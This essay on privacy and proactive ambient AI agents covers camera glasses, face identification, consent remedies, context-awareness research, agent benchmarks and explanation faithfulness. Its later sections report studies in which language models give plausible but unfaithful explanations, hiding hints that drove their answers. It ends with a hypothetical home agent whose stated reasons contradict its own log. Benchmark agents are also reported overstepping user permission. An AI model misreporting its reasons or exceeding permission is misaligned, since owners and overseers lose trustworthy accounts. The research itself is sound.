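Google Glass, which early users could buy from 2013, was the first recording headset that many people saw in public. It put a small display and an obvious camera on the wearer's face. People worried that it was filming them, and it interrupted conversations. People called wearers "glassholes", and at least one Seattle bar banned the device before it went on sale. Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, attributes its discontinuation partly to privacy concerns. Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015 but kept a version for businesses until 2023.

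The public could thus in effect reject Glass, but only because they could recognise it. Today's camera glasses look like ordinary glasses, so people have much less to react to. O'Hagan and colleagues warned in 2022 that everyday headsets risked another mass rejection, but sales have since grown quickly.

Around the time of Google Glass, Tamara Denning and her colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed people in cafés about a researcher sitting nearby who wore a mock-up of recording glasses. Reactions were mostly indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from a phone said recording would be easy and subtle. Some wanted the wearer to ask permission, and some were interested in devices that could block recording. Their indifference is more convincing than a survey answer because they had the glasses in front of them, but they were reacting only to recording.

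O'Hagan and colleagues surveyed 102 people online about what an always-on headset might do. They showed participants short descriptions and videos of 11 activities, from ordinary camera use to estimating a stranger's emotions or pulse. For each activity, they asked who should need consent and how much a bystander should be able to see of what the headset was doing.

More than half of the respondents did not know that headsets might estimate emotions and mental processes, or physical states such as heart rate. Over 80% wanted strangers' headsets to exclude them by default from both kinds of estimate and from 3D modelling. About three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about these activities and three others, including identifying people from their faces and inferring traits such as race or sexuality. Nearly half wanted to see, in real time, everything a headset was doing if nobody had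 asked for their consent. Respondents were less concerned about a headset changing how they looked to the wearer or removing them from view, which takes no personal information from them.

The same respondents asked for less disclosure when they imagined being the wearer. The Chinese survey of recording lights found a similar division between wearers and bystanders. Olivetti's staff got used to being located by the Active Badge partly because their own calls reached them, whereas a stranger on a train gets nothing from someone else's glasses. A bystander could therefore meet such glasses every day and never have the experience that reassured the badge wearers.

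The Glasgow sample was far from typical, because O'Hagan and colleagues recruited mainly through online groups for people interested in augmented and virtual reality, and 80% of respondents were under 35. If even they didn't know what headsets could do, the general public probably knows less. About 55% felt less comfortable with headsets after the survey than before, but this is harder to interpret because they had just seen a series of worrying examples and none of them was describing an encounter with a real headset. One respondent could not see how anyone would collect consent for many of these activities, but added, "I still feel that it should be gathered in some way."

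### When the glasses know who you are

Most people in a public place are anonymous to one another, and this has protected them from the worst effects of recording. A photograph of a stranger on a train is usually harmless unless someone recognises them, but face recognition removes the protection of anonymity.

Takhshid describes $999 glasses from Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, that would let a wearer identify a stranger from up to ten feet away. Clearview was pitching them to the military, but ordinary buyers may be able to identify strangers without a special product. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's glasses to a computer. A face-search service found other photos of a person in the video, a language model picked out a name from the web pages where those photos appeared, and people-search sites supplied details such as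 a home address. The students published a demonstration as a warning and did not release the code.

This means consent would have to cover combining records as well as sharing them. The photos and address records already existed, and each may have been harmless on its own. The person may even have agreed to post some of them. But nobody asked whether a man at the next table, whose first name they might not know, could combine them to find out where they lived while deciding whether to start a conversation.

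Someone wearing an Active Badge could stop being tracked by taking it off, but people can't do that when an agent recognises them by their face. An agent with a memory could track a woman without knowing her name. It could recognise her face on Tuesday and again on Friday, and tell its owner that she takes the 8:15 train and usually gets off at the hospital.

Identification also has good uses. Takhshid cites a report that Ukrainian officials used Clearview to find more than 190 children whom Russians had taken across the border. Some of the Glasgow respondents thought that police officers and medical staff should have access to some of this information, and three said that people with accessibility needs should. Glasses could tell a blind person that a friend is across the room, using only a list of friends who had agreed to be identified. But I think searching everyone's face is the one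 capability here that ordinary wearers should not have at all, because no notice could reach people early enough to let them refuse.

### Five remedies and their objections

Chen and colleagues found that researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks, or 27.1%. They had only proposed a response to another 70, and had proposed nothing for the remaining 16. Responses that give affected people a say were especially underdeveloped. Researchers had tested ways to filter out voices and crop images, but had mostly only proposed bystander opt-outs and real-time consent.

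Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver, wants regulators to require "privacy frictions" in wearable recorders, which are noticeable steps that alert people when the device is collecting their information. The law would then presume that those people consented unless they objected. She compares this to the terms sealed inside a software box, which American courts have sometimes enforced if the buyer had a fair chance to read them and return the product. A 2009 bill in Congress would have required a similar friction by making phone cameras play an audible shutter sound, but it did not pass.

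Presumed consent has the same weakness as the sealed terms. Takhshid concedes that it isn't true consent to everything a device may do with the data. People may stay silent because they agree, or because they missed the signal, misunderstood it or wanted to avoid a scene. Her proposal also leaves out people who are only incidentally present.

A stronger friction would require people's consent before the device keeps their voices. Rewind, a company developing a recording pendant, suggested that the pendant keep only the voices of its owner and of people who had agreed aloud. The pendant would have to analyse a stranger's voice to know that it should discard it, and Takhshid asks what it would do with a child's voice. Even so, this is the only version that protects people who say nothing. Rewind's other idea, to store written summaries instead of transcripts, would not have protected Pero's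 friend, whose gossip was stored as a summary.

**Opt-out signals.** A person could carry a signal that tells devices to leave them out. At the MIT Media Lab, Gong built 30 wearable privacy badges that communicated with the building's sensors by radio and infrared. At PARC, Spreitzer and Theimer gave each person a software agent that managed their location data, which gave them primary control over who could find them. This made some searches slower, especially those that combined place and identity, such as asking who was in a room.

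These designs suited buildings where one organisation ran all the sensors. On a street, every manufacturer's devices would have to recognise and obey the same signal. Researchers whom O'Hagan and colleagues cite have tried hand gestures, which people can make by accident or misread, and wearable tags that make a camera blur the wearer's face. Others stored people's preferences online and used face recognition to look them up. A participant in one of these studies said the server bothered them as much as the headset did. Typically more than 70% of the Glasgow respondents liked the idea of setting their preferences in advance, but some people in other research thought the responsibility should fall on the person wearing the device. I agree with them, because with an opt-out signal, people who haven't heard of it are assumed to be willing.

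**Processing on the device.** If glasses analyse images themselves and then discard them, no company receives a stranger's picture. One Glasgow respondent said that local storage would change how concerned they were. This protects people well against companies and data breaches, but much less against the owner, who may be the person they are worried about. An ex-partner's glasses could still keep a diary without using the cloud. Bystanders also can't tell whether the images were processed on the device, just as they can't tell whether Meta's automatic blurring was applied. Chen and colleagues describe a system that crops a headset's images and asks for confirmation before uploading them, but it asks the user, not the people in the picture.

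**Bans in certain places.** Meta advises wearers to turn off their glasses in places such as doctors' offices, locker rooms, schools and places of worship. A ban in such places can be useful even if it doesn't catch everyone. A person in a changing room can object without having to argue about whether the camera is on, and staff don't have to decide each case. Takhshid doubts that place bans would be easy to enforce. Inconspicuous cameras make enforcement harder, and some people can't simply take off their smart glasses because they have prescription lenses. Bans are the cheapest of these remedies, and they work best where recording would do the most harm.

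Want and colleagues suggested in 1992 that if employers abused location systems, legislation might stop them from forcing staff to wear locators and from using location logs to assess productivity or as the only grounds for dismissal. Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that California has passed four laws that set initial limits on automation at work. The laws came as a coalition of research and labour organisations described dozens of platforms that collect data on workers, often without their knowledge or consent and sometimes outside working hours.

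The law is much weaker between private individuals. US recording-consent laws mostly protect conversations, and people can generally film one another in public. Europe's GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes. People also have to find out about a recording before they can complain. Saucedo learned of one from a page of notes and could sue a hospital group. Someone recorded by a stranger's glasses on a train has no notes to read and no such institution to sue, so rules for glasses would have to bind the companies that make them, before anyone wears them.

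## Context: whether a system can infer what people want

An agent that could tell what people wanted would seldom need to ask them. The assistant in Malkin's study attempted this on a small scale by learning to predict people's answers to permission requests. Researchers have disputed since about 2000 whether such predictions can be good enough to act on. The critics argued partly from the limits of the machines they had, so progress in AI threatens their conclusion more than any other lesson from the field.

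### Context as information

Dey and Abowd, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, defined context as whatever information helps to describe the circumstances of an "entity". By this they meant any person, place or thing that matters when someone uses a program, and they counted the user and the program as entities too. Earlier definitions mostly listed examples, such as location and temperature, which left designers unsure whether anything not listed counted as context.

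Dey and Abowd's new definition gave them a way to test whether a piece of information is context. When someone is adding up a list of weights in a spreadsheet, their country is context because it determines whether the total should appear in pounds or kilograms. The presence of other people in the room is not, because it makes no difference to the task. Dey and Abowd considered location, identity, time and activity the most important kinds of context, partly because a program can use them to find other relevant information. For example, a program that knows who someone is can look up their phone number and their friends.

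They called a system context-aware if it uses context to give people information or services relevant to their task. Sensors would collect the facts, because typing them in is tedious and most users wouldn't know which ones a program needs. Designers would decide what the facts meant. In one example, a handheld tour guide shows information about a site when a visitor walks up to it. Its designer built in the assumption that people who approach a site are interested in it, so the guide doesn't work out why a visitor is there. A visitor who is only sheltering from the rain sees the same page. That is harmless, but other wrong assumptions do more harm.

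### The case against inference

Bellotti and Edwards opened their 2001 essay with a costlier case. Someone is dictating a document in a context-aware building when another person asks the building to find them and open a channel. The building could connect the two, ask first, or reply that the person is busy. The best choice may depend on whether the document is a resignation letter, how the person feels about the caller, and whether they are wearing a suit, a robe or nothing at all. Bellotti and Edwards concluded that such a system must defer to its user. Their argument has three premises:

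1. The right action depends on people's intentions, moods and relationships.
2. Machines cannot reliably sense or infer these things, and designers cannot write them into a program in advance.
3. People will not keep a system informed about them.

A thermostat can measure a room's temperature but can't tell whether the room is too hot for its owner, because a setting that usually suits her may not when she has just come back from a run. Relationships are even harder to infer. A system can record that one employee manages another, but not whether the manager trusts the employee, or with what. Asking people to keep a system informed may not work either, since experience with media spaces had shown that they forgot to update even stable settings, such as whose connections they would accept.

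Bellotti and Edwards accepted that machines can act alone in narrow conditions. Airliners can largely fly themselves, but developing the Boeing 777 took 10,000 people four years. They also thought inference could sometimes be useful if users could see what the system had concluded and overrule it.

Saul Greenberg, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, made a related argument in the same journal issue. He doubted that designers could list in advance every situation people might be in, know which data would identify each one, or say what a system should do about it. Thomas Erickson of IBM proposed in 2002 that machines should gather the data and people should judge what it means. For example, a phone might show a caller that its owner had sat still in a dim, noisy place for 45 minutes, and the caller would guess that the owner was at a show.

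Dourish raised a deeper objection in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*. He thought that system builders treated context as information that they could define in advance, that stayed the same from one occasion to the next, and that was separate from what people were doing. In his view, people produce context as they act, by treating some things as relevant and others as background. For example, two friends discussing a book ignore where they are until one says the place is too public, which makes their location relevant to the conversation.

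The same can happen to the spreadsheet. If the weights belong to patients in a clinic, the other people in the room matter, even though the sum is the same. A designer could add a rule for clinics, but Dourish argues that no list of rules would ever be complete, because people keep changing what is relevant.

By 2006 Yvonne Rogers had seen several years of disappointing prototypes, and she predicted that systems that inferred what people wanted and acted on it would succeed only in "highly constrained settings".

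### Four tests of proactive agents

Researchers now test proactive agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and occasionally with real users.

**Phones.** *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a phone user's profile, the phone's state, facts such as the weather, and a record of the user's most recent actions. The model had to choose from 63 phone functions or do nothing. Each of the 3,660 test cases had up to three acceptable answers, and a model succeeded only if its choice would have had the same effect as one of them. The false trigger rate is the share of cases needing no action in which the model acted anyway.

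*PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,100 households with residents, appliances and memories. Models answered questions about a household, recommended appliance features, and wrote plans, such as one to start first aid, alert a carer and switch off a dangerous appliance. They did these tasks once with all the household's facts given to them and once having to look the facts up.

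*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated personal apps for e-mail, calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, along with files and databases. If a trip appeared in the calendar, for instance, an agent might check which supplies were missing and whether it had permission to buy them. It could then do nothing, remind the user, prepare an action or carry it out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models and accepted doing nothing when it was the right choice.

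*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an agent that watches a computer screen, keeps a memory and offers help when it expects the user to want it. Coco learns from whether the user accepts or dismisses an offer, and from when the user asks for help that Coco hasn't offered. The researchers tested it on simulated users with four sets of preferences, and then ten people used it for a week.

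Coco's F1 score combines precision (P), the share of offers that people wanted, with recall (R), the share of needs that the agent noticed. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so an agent can't score well by offering help constantly or by rarely offering it. A perfect agent would score 1.

| Test | Leading result | Unwanted interventions |
|---|---|---|
| ProactiveMobile, first models | 20.8% success for a small model trained on the task, 11.4% for GPT-5 | 13.8% and 39.2% of cases needing no action |
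| ProactiveMobile, newer models | 41.2% success for a specialised system, 33.7% for GPT-5.5 | 7.2% and 23.8% of cases needing no action |
| PersonalHomeBench | 86.6% of factual questions right with the facts supplied, 77.5% when looking them up | Not measured |
| HALO | 72.9% of responses acceptable | 27.4% of all ten models' responses came too early or went too far |
| Coco, simulated users | F1 of 0.48, up from 0.19 before learning | 24.9% false alarms, up from 4.7% |
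| Coco, ten real users | F1 of 0.52 after a week, up from 0.20 | Counted, but not reported separately |

*Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer ProactiveMobile results. Its system uses a very small model to decide whether to act, and calls a larger one only if it should. It succeeded in 65.2% of the cases that described the user's activity in words, but in only 17.2% of those that showed it in screenshots.

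Progress on this benchmark has been fast, but even the best false trigger rate would be hard to live with. Suppose an agent considers acting every five minutes over a 16-hour day and never has a good reason to. At a rate of 7.2%, it would interrupt its owner about 14 times, and at GPT-5.5's rate about 46 times. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark's cases are not a sample of anyone's real day, but an agent with so many chances to make a mistake needs a very low error rate.

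Success on ProactiveMobile also doesn't mean that a model gave a real person what they wanted. Six AI models proposed what the user in each case might want next, another model grouped their proposals, and human experts checked the result for accuracy and feasibility. The test therefore measures agreement with a plausible guess, and a model could lose points for an idea that the user would have preferred.

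PersonalHomeBench provides less evidence on whether a system can infer what people want than its subject suggests. The models it tested scored worst at operating software. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had all the facts, 79.5% of the steps in its plans would run, but only 3.0% would when it had to use tools. That rose to 42.8% when it revised its plans after criticism. These are failures of execution, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The residents were imaginary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged how satisfied they would be, although four human annotators never completely disagreed with its judgements.

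HALO is the most informative of the benchmarks because people judged the responses and the models could choose to do nothing. In 61.2% of the 3,575 rejected responses, the model intervened too early or did more than the evidence or the user's permission supported. This complaint about overeager machines would have been familiar to Rogers's generation of researchers. The two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed silent in about 30% of cases, while most of the others did so in 5% or fewer.

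HALO did not involve real users either. Its annotators, who came from broadly similar backgrounds, judged responses on behalf of fictional people. They judged each response separately, so HALO did not test how people react to repeated reminders over a day. These weaknesses are common in the research. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence comes mostly from constructed samples, offline replays and short simulations. It recommends measuring what an intervention adds compared with staying silent.

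### How the three premises have held up

The new research supports the premise that the right action depends on the person. Shao and colleagues had a model label the same computer sessions for four simulated users, including one who wanted as much automation as possible and another who wanted help only when stuck. After learning, Coco's score for a user described as eager but hands-on rose from 0.14 to 0.81. For the user who wanted help only when stuck, it stayed at 0.39, so Coco got no better at leaving that user alone.

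The premise about machines has held up worst. Designers no longer have to write every situation into a program, so Greenberg's objection about listing them is much weaker. HALO's scenarios cover ten areas of life, from family care to finance, and a general model handled nearly three-quarters of the scenarios acceptably without area-specific rules. Models can also use facts that designers in 2001 could not have represented. The facts Coco used included rules it had written for itself. When one of the researchers used it for a week, it learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant it could help. By the fifth day it stayed silent when the researcher was only scrolling through the document. By the seventh it distinguished filling a gap in a text, where the researcher welcomed help, from adding verified material, which the researcher preferred to do alone.

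These rules come close to answering Dourish, because under them the same word on the screen means different things depending on what the person is doing with it. But they are still summaries of past occasions. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may replay a procedure that worked once in a situation it no longer fits. For example, the researcher might want help with verified material on the evening before a deadline, and nothing Coco had learned would suggest it.

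Coco largely avoids the problem that people won't keep a system informed. Its users didn't have to maintain a profile, because it could learn from the suggestions they dismissed. Learning from reactions even worked better than being told users' preferences. One small model averaged 0.39 when the researchers gave it an accurate description of each simulated user's preferences, and 0.48 when it learned from feedback instead. The drawback is that the agent has to watch the screen all the time, which Shao and colleagues made more acceptable by running it on the user's own hardware.

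The results from the week with real users are encouraging, but only ten people took part. Six of them got no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six later received some that they rated as helpful. The researchers counted a missed need only if the user asked for help directly, so Coco probably missed more needs than its score reflects.

Rogers's forecast has therefore been only partly right. Systems that infer what people want no longer have to be limited to a single building or task that their designers modelled in advance. But the results don't show that these systems can act on their inferences unsupervised, since even the best model tested on HALO gave unacceptable responses more than a quarter of the time. None of these tests included the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so the current rate is probably lower.

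### Three reasons an agent gets it wrong

An agent can misjudge what someone wants because it reasons badly from the evidence, because it lacks evidence, or because the person hasn't yet decided what they want. Critics around 2001 tended to treat these as one problem. The distinction matters now because better models solve the first problem, help with the second, and do very little about the third.

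**Poor reasoning.** In one HALO scenario about a family message, a stored instruction allowed the agent to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 and a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, both found the instruction. Qwen correctly sent just those two words, but Claude added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Claude had all the evidence it needed, so a model with better reasoning could have avoided the error.

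Mistakes of this kind are falling quickly, and there is no obvious reason for the decline to stop. At 623 points where annotators had judged both models, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened 29 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its responses were acceptable 15 points more often. Much of its improvement came from not intervening when people were better left alone.

Developers can also reduce a model's false triggers by making it less likely to act even when it should. When Kong and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning before recommending anything, its false trigger rate fell to 2.1%, but its success rate also fell, from 20.8% to 8.0%. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), another test of phone agents, counts "false passivity" as a failure alongside unwarranted intervention. In one case, an agent did nothing when it should have started a grandmother's usual morning weather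 routine.

In HALO, 59.0% of reminders were acceptable when the model had read relevant files or records, compared with 40.8% when it had not. The gap narrowed to about nine points after Pei and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and situations. Better models help because they know where to look. But HALO's designers made sure the evidence was somewhere in the files. In a real home, much of what matters is not in anyone's files, such as an agreement two people made in the car or an old quarrel they no longer mention.

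More sensors would capture some of this, but they would also reduce privacy, including for people who never agreed to it. A larger memory also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an agent checks each stored memory to decide whether to mention it now, and wrongly judges 1% of irrelevant memories to be relevant. With 100 irrelevant memories and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500, a false alarm is almost certain. The agent can require stronger evidence before speaking, but then it will miss more of the reminders that people need. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) finds that, at a fixed rate of false alarms, the share of useful reminders an agent can catch shrinks as its memory grows. A better model makes fewer errors per memory, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

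An agent can also get evidence by asking the person. This takes some of their attention, but they can often say in a few words what no sensor could detect. Better models are also better at choosing what to ask.

People often decide whether they want something only when they see it offered. In tests of ProAgent, an assistant that works from sensor data, people marked the moments when help would have been useful, and the developers counted help at any other moment as a false detection. *ProAgent* (2025) reports that some of these detections may not have been errors. For example, the system offered price comparisons while people were browsing products, and people may find such help reasonable once they see it, even if they hadn't marked the moment beforehand.

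If someone didn't want a price comparison until an agent showed it to them, the agent made an offer they accepted rather than inferring a want. This complicates measuring whether an agent infers wants correctly. There is nothing wrong with making such offers, and good waiters do it too, but an agent that learns from acceptance may get better at persuading people instead of understanding them.

The opposite mistake is to treat a habit as a decision. In one KnowU-Bench case, Bob messages the user his new number, and the correct behaviour is to do nothing because the imaginary user doesn't usually save contacts. But plenty of people who never save contacts would be glad to have it done for them, and others have left Bob out of their phone on purpose. The benchmark has only one right answer, although a user may not have a preference until the agent asks.

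Better models can predict what people are likely to choose, and these predictions are often good enough. If someone has accepted the same grocery order for 30 weeks, waiting for them to decide again each time would be tiresome. But when the person would have stopped to think, a prediction doesn't settle what they should get. This part of Bellotti and Edwards's argument doesn't depend on the technology of 2001, and it matches Dourish's claim that people determine what is relevant as they go along.

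### A call during a hard conversation

Maya is at her kitchen table, telling her father he should stop driving. Her brother calls. The agent that manages her calls can ring the kitchen speaker, take a message, or silently show her brother's name on a screen by the door.

A context-aware system of 2005 would probably have rung, because its data showed that Maya was at home in the evening with nothing in her calendar and that her brother was on the list of people who could always reach her. An agent with a current model and a microphone could pick up the subject of the conversation, the long silences and the father's short answers, and conclude that this is a bad moment. Bellotti and Edwards thought that no system could reliably tell such a conversation from any other. Models are overcoming that limit on reasoning, but only by listening to the father, who may never have agreed to it.

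Now suppose that Maya and her brother met for lunch, and he promised to ring at eight to back her up. The agent wasn't there, so it holds the one call she is waiting for. No model could infer the promise from what the agent can hear in the kitchen. But the agent can ask the brother whether the call can wait, without interrupting Maya, and he will say that she is expecting him. Erickson's phone would have gone further, telling the caller what was happening and letting him decide. Here, though, that information is her father's as much as hers, and he may not want his son to know how the conversation is going.

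In another version, the brother has promised nothing and is ringing to chat, and Maya hasn't considered whether to bring him into the conversation. When she sees his name, she may be relieved, or she may realise that her father will feel his children are ganging up on him. Her choice may depend on what her father said ten seconds earlier. The agent can infer that she usually takes her brother's calls, but until she sees his name, she hasn't made the decision it is trying to predict.

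Showing the name on the screen suits this version best. Maya only has to glance at it, she can decide what to do, and her father may not even notice. It would be the wrong approach if the brother told the agent that their mother had fallen. A good model is valuable here because it can recognise from his answer that the call should interrupt them, even though nobody wrote a rule for this case.

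## Intelligibility: explaining what the system inferred

If Maya's agent stops her brother's call from getting through, she will want to know why. A useful answer would cover what the agent heard in the kitchen, what it concluded from that, and whether it was following a rule she had set. Bellotti and Edwards called this intelligibility, meaning that a system can show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They paired it with accountability, meaning that when a system carries one person's actions to others, it should show them who is acting so that they can hold that person to account.

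Both ideas followed from Bellotti and Edwards's doubts about inference. If a machine can't reliably work out what people want, people need enough information to judge for themselves. Models now infer much better than Bellotti and Edwards expected, so people will need explanations less often. But an agent that is usually right gives its owner little practice in working out what went wrong, so a good explanation matters more when it fails.

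### A thermostat and four principles

A thermostat is intelligible without explaining anything in words. It displays the target temperature, so if the room is hot and the setting looks reasonable, the owner can deduce that the air conditioning has failed. If the thermostat had no display, or she didn't know where it was, the air conditioning would work just as well, but she couldn't diagnose a failure.

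Systems that deal with people need more than a display. Bellotti and Edwards proposed four principles:

- **Inform** people of what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation.
- **Give feedback** before and after an act. Before it, people should be able to find out what will happen if they go ahead. Afterwards, they should be able to see what they have done.
- **Disclose who is acting**, what they are doing and what they have done, especially when people share information that isn't public.
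- **Give control** to the user over anything the system or other people do that affects her, and defer to her when interests conflict.

One of Bellotti and Edwards's examples is a system that detects colleagues at a conference, infers that they want to share their notes, and publishes the notes automatically. Under the first principle, the system would tell people when such a session begins and how it decides who is in it, since infrared stays within one room but radio can include someone next door. Under the third, the owner of the notes could learn who had read or copied them, and how often. Bellotti and Edwards expected that systems without such disclosure would cause problems like the ones that led to caller ID.

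### Applications cut off from their own evidence

Bellotti and Edwards were responding to a design by Dey, Abowd and Daniel Salber, in which ready-made components did the sensing and interpreting and passed their conclusions to whichever application needed them. The design is sensible because programmers can reuse the components. But an application that receives only the conclusion "meeting in progress" has no information about whether it came from a calendar entry, a microphone or two badges in the same room. The application therefore can't show the user what the conclusion was based on, or which part to correct.

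Details hidden inside a system's components matter little if the application only displays where an object is, but they matter a great deal once it interprets what people are doing and acts on it. Bellotti and Edwards wanted designers to be able to retrieve these details. They also thought inference belonged inside the application, which has the relevant domain knowledge and interacts with the user closely enough to ask her.

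Developers of ambient agents often use one model to interpret what is happening and a second program to act on it. In the VisionClaw glasses, the first model interpreted video and audio, then passed the wearer's request to a program that carried it out. If the model misread a receipt, the program received the wrong words with no indication that they came from a blurred image. Even an exact record of the program's actions might not help anyone find the mistake.

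### What people did with explanations

Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, describe Laksa, an app that told friends, relatives and colleagues whether the phone's owner was available. It inferred this from the owner's location, movement, schedule and ringer setting, nearby sounds, and who was asking. Twelve people, only one of whom had trained in a computer-related field, each spent about two and a half hours acting out scenes around a university campus. Lim and Dey fed the app recorded sensor data so they could control when its inferences were right or wrong.

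In one scene, the participant was squatting to reach a book on a low library shelf when a co-worker's call rang loudly. The Laksa app had wrongly placed her in a nearby office. Participants could ask the app several kinds of questions about errors like this.

| Question | What the answer contained | Answer in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The readings or rules behind the conclusion | The phone's estimated position overlapped the area marked as the office |
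| Why not? | What ruled out a different conclusion | The estimated position did not overlap the area marked as the library |
| How to? | The conditions that normally lead to a conclusion | The rules for being "semi-available", one of which required being in the library |
| What if? | The conclusion under conditions the user enters | With the place set to the library and the ringer to silent, "semi-available" |

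The app could also list its inputs and its other possible conclusions, define its terms, and show how certain it was.

People used the explanations most when Laksa seemed to have made a mistake. They tended to start with "why" or with the list of inputs. To find out why the app had not inferred what they expected, several looked up the general rule and compared it by hand with the current readings, although the "why not" explanation would have identified the relevant condition. One man read the rule that his friend would have to be talking to count as unavailable, and thought it meant that the friend was talking.

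Participants also wanted far less detail than the app offered. Some explanations gave up to nine reasons, but most participants looked at only one to three of the features behind a conclusion about movement or sound. One woman felt that the more she asked, the less she learned about what her friend was doing. Participants liked seeing a single figure for certainty, but it could mislead them. One accepted that a friend was listening to music because the app reported 93% certainty, and was confused to learn that the app was wrong.

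In the library call, all five participants blamed the app once they had seen the availability status. The explanation then showed them that the app had located them poorly and that the office and library were very close together. Two became harsher because they expected indoor location to be as precise as satellite navigation. Three forgave the app because they now understood how hard the case was. Lim and Dey called explanations a "double-edged sword", since the same facts can reveal a difficult situation or an incompetent system. Five people are too few to show which reaction is more common.

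Larger controlled studies by the same researchers support both points. In the first, they and a colleague showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested how well people understood it. Explanations of why the system had acted led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had not done something else led to less understanding. In a later study of a location-aware and a sound-aware application, explanations improved people's impressions of the application when its certainty was high, but worsened them when it behaved appropriately with low certainty.

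The second result is a problem for anyone who wants companies to explain their products, because a company loses goodwill when it admits that a correct action was partly a guess. But the explanation doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. Someone who learns that the app was only 55% sure, and trusts it less, has probably understood it better than someone who saw only that it was right. The researchers measured people's opinions of the application, and a good explanation should sometimes lower those opinions.

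### Fluent answers and actual causes

Laksa's explanations were often too technical, but the software built them from the same rules and statistical models that had produced its conclusions. When asked why it did something, a language model writes new text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents this as two steps, in which the model produces a decision from its input and then an explanation from the input and the decision. The explanation doesn't have to draw on whatever caused the decision.

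*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations. Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility because nobody can simply read the causes of a decision from a model's internal computations.

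Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing one thing in the input and watching the result. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of a model judging a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The researchers add the word "secretly". If the judgement changes, the word influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

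In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, pairing 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and products often hide or collapse that reasoning. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%.

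Young's keyword search was crude, because a word such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. Some of the models may also have reached the wrong answer without the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight models with a different measure and found that they acknowledged rule-breaking hints most often, whereas the answers in Young's data mostly omitted such hints. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. But both studies found very large differences between models, so an owner can't assume that one assistant's explanations are as reliable as another's.

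Some evidence also supports models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would judge a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

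But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with a rate of about 7% for the larger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would have expected it to let the car continue again when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, but it swerved into the men. If the 7% rate carried over to a home agent whose owner asked for one explanation a day, she would get about two seriously misleading ones a month, and she couldn't identify them from their wording.

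Better models may still explain their own answers unfaithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change for their answer to change, then checked whether that change worked. Faithfulness rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar improvement within one family of open-weight models but no clear trend among proprietary models, and suggested that size stops helping once models reach a modest level of ability.

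*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that models' explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have an advantage over outside observers counts against the strongest version of that view. The position paper also notes that a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and explain itself differently too. An explanation may therefore be a fair guide to how a model tends to behave but a poor guide to why it did one particular thing.

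Ambient agents have to explain particular actions, often hours later. By then the sensor readings may no longer be in the model's input, and the company may have replaced the model. Unless the agent saved those details, it can only reconstruct an explanation. An action also rarely comes from a single decision. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that explaining an agent's behavior means accounting for its sequence of actions and tool uses as well as its final text.

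### Why the heating went down

Suppose Ines comes home on a cold evening and finds the house at 16 °C. Tom's mother, who is staying with them and doesn't carry a phone, is asleep upstairs. Ines asks the home agent why it turned the heating down. It replies that nobody was at home and that she likes to save energy.

This answer doesn't match the agent's activity log. It is still good by ordinary standards, since it is short, polite and relevant and gives the two reasons most people would expect.

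| Time | Logged event |
|---|---|
| 17:40 | Phone locations read: Ines away, Tom away |
| 17:40 | Hall motion sensor read: no movement for 50 minutes |
| 17:41 | Memory retrieved: "Tom says the house is too hot", saved on 2 December from a conversation in the kitchen |
| 17:41 | Conclusion stored: house empty |
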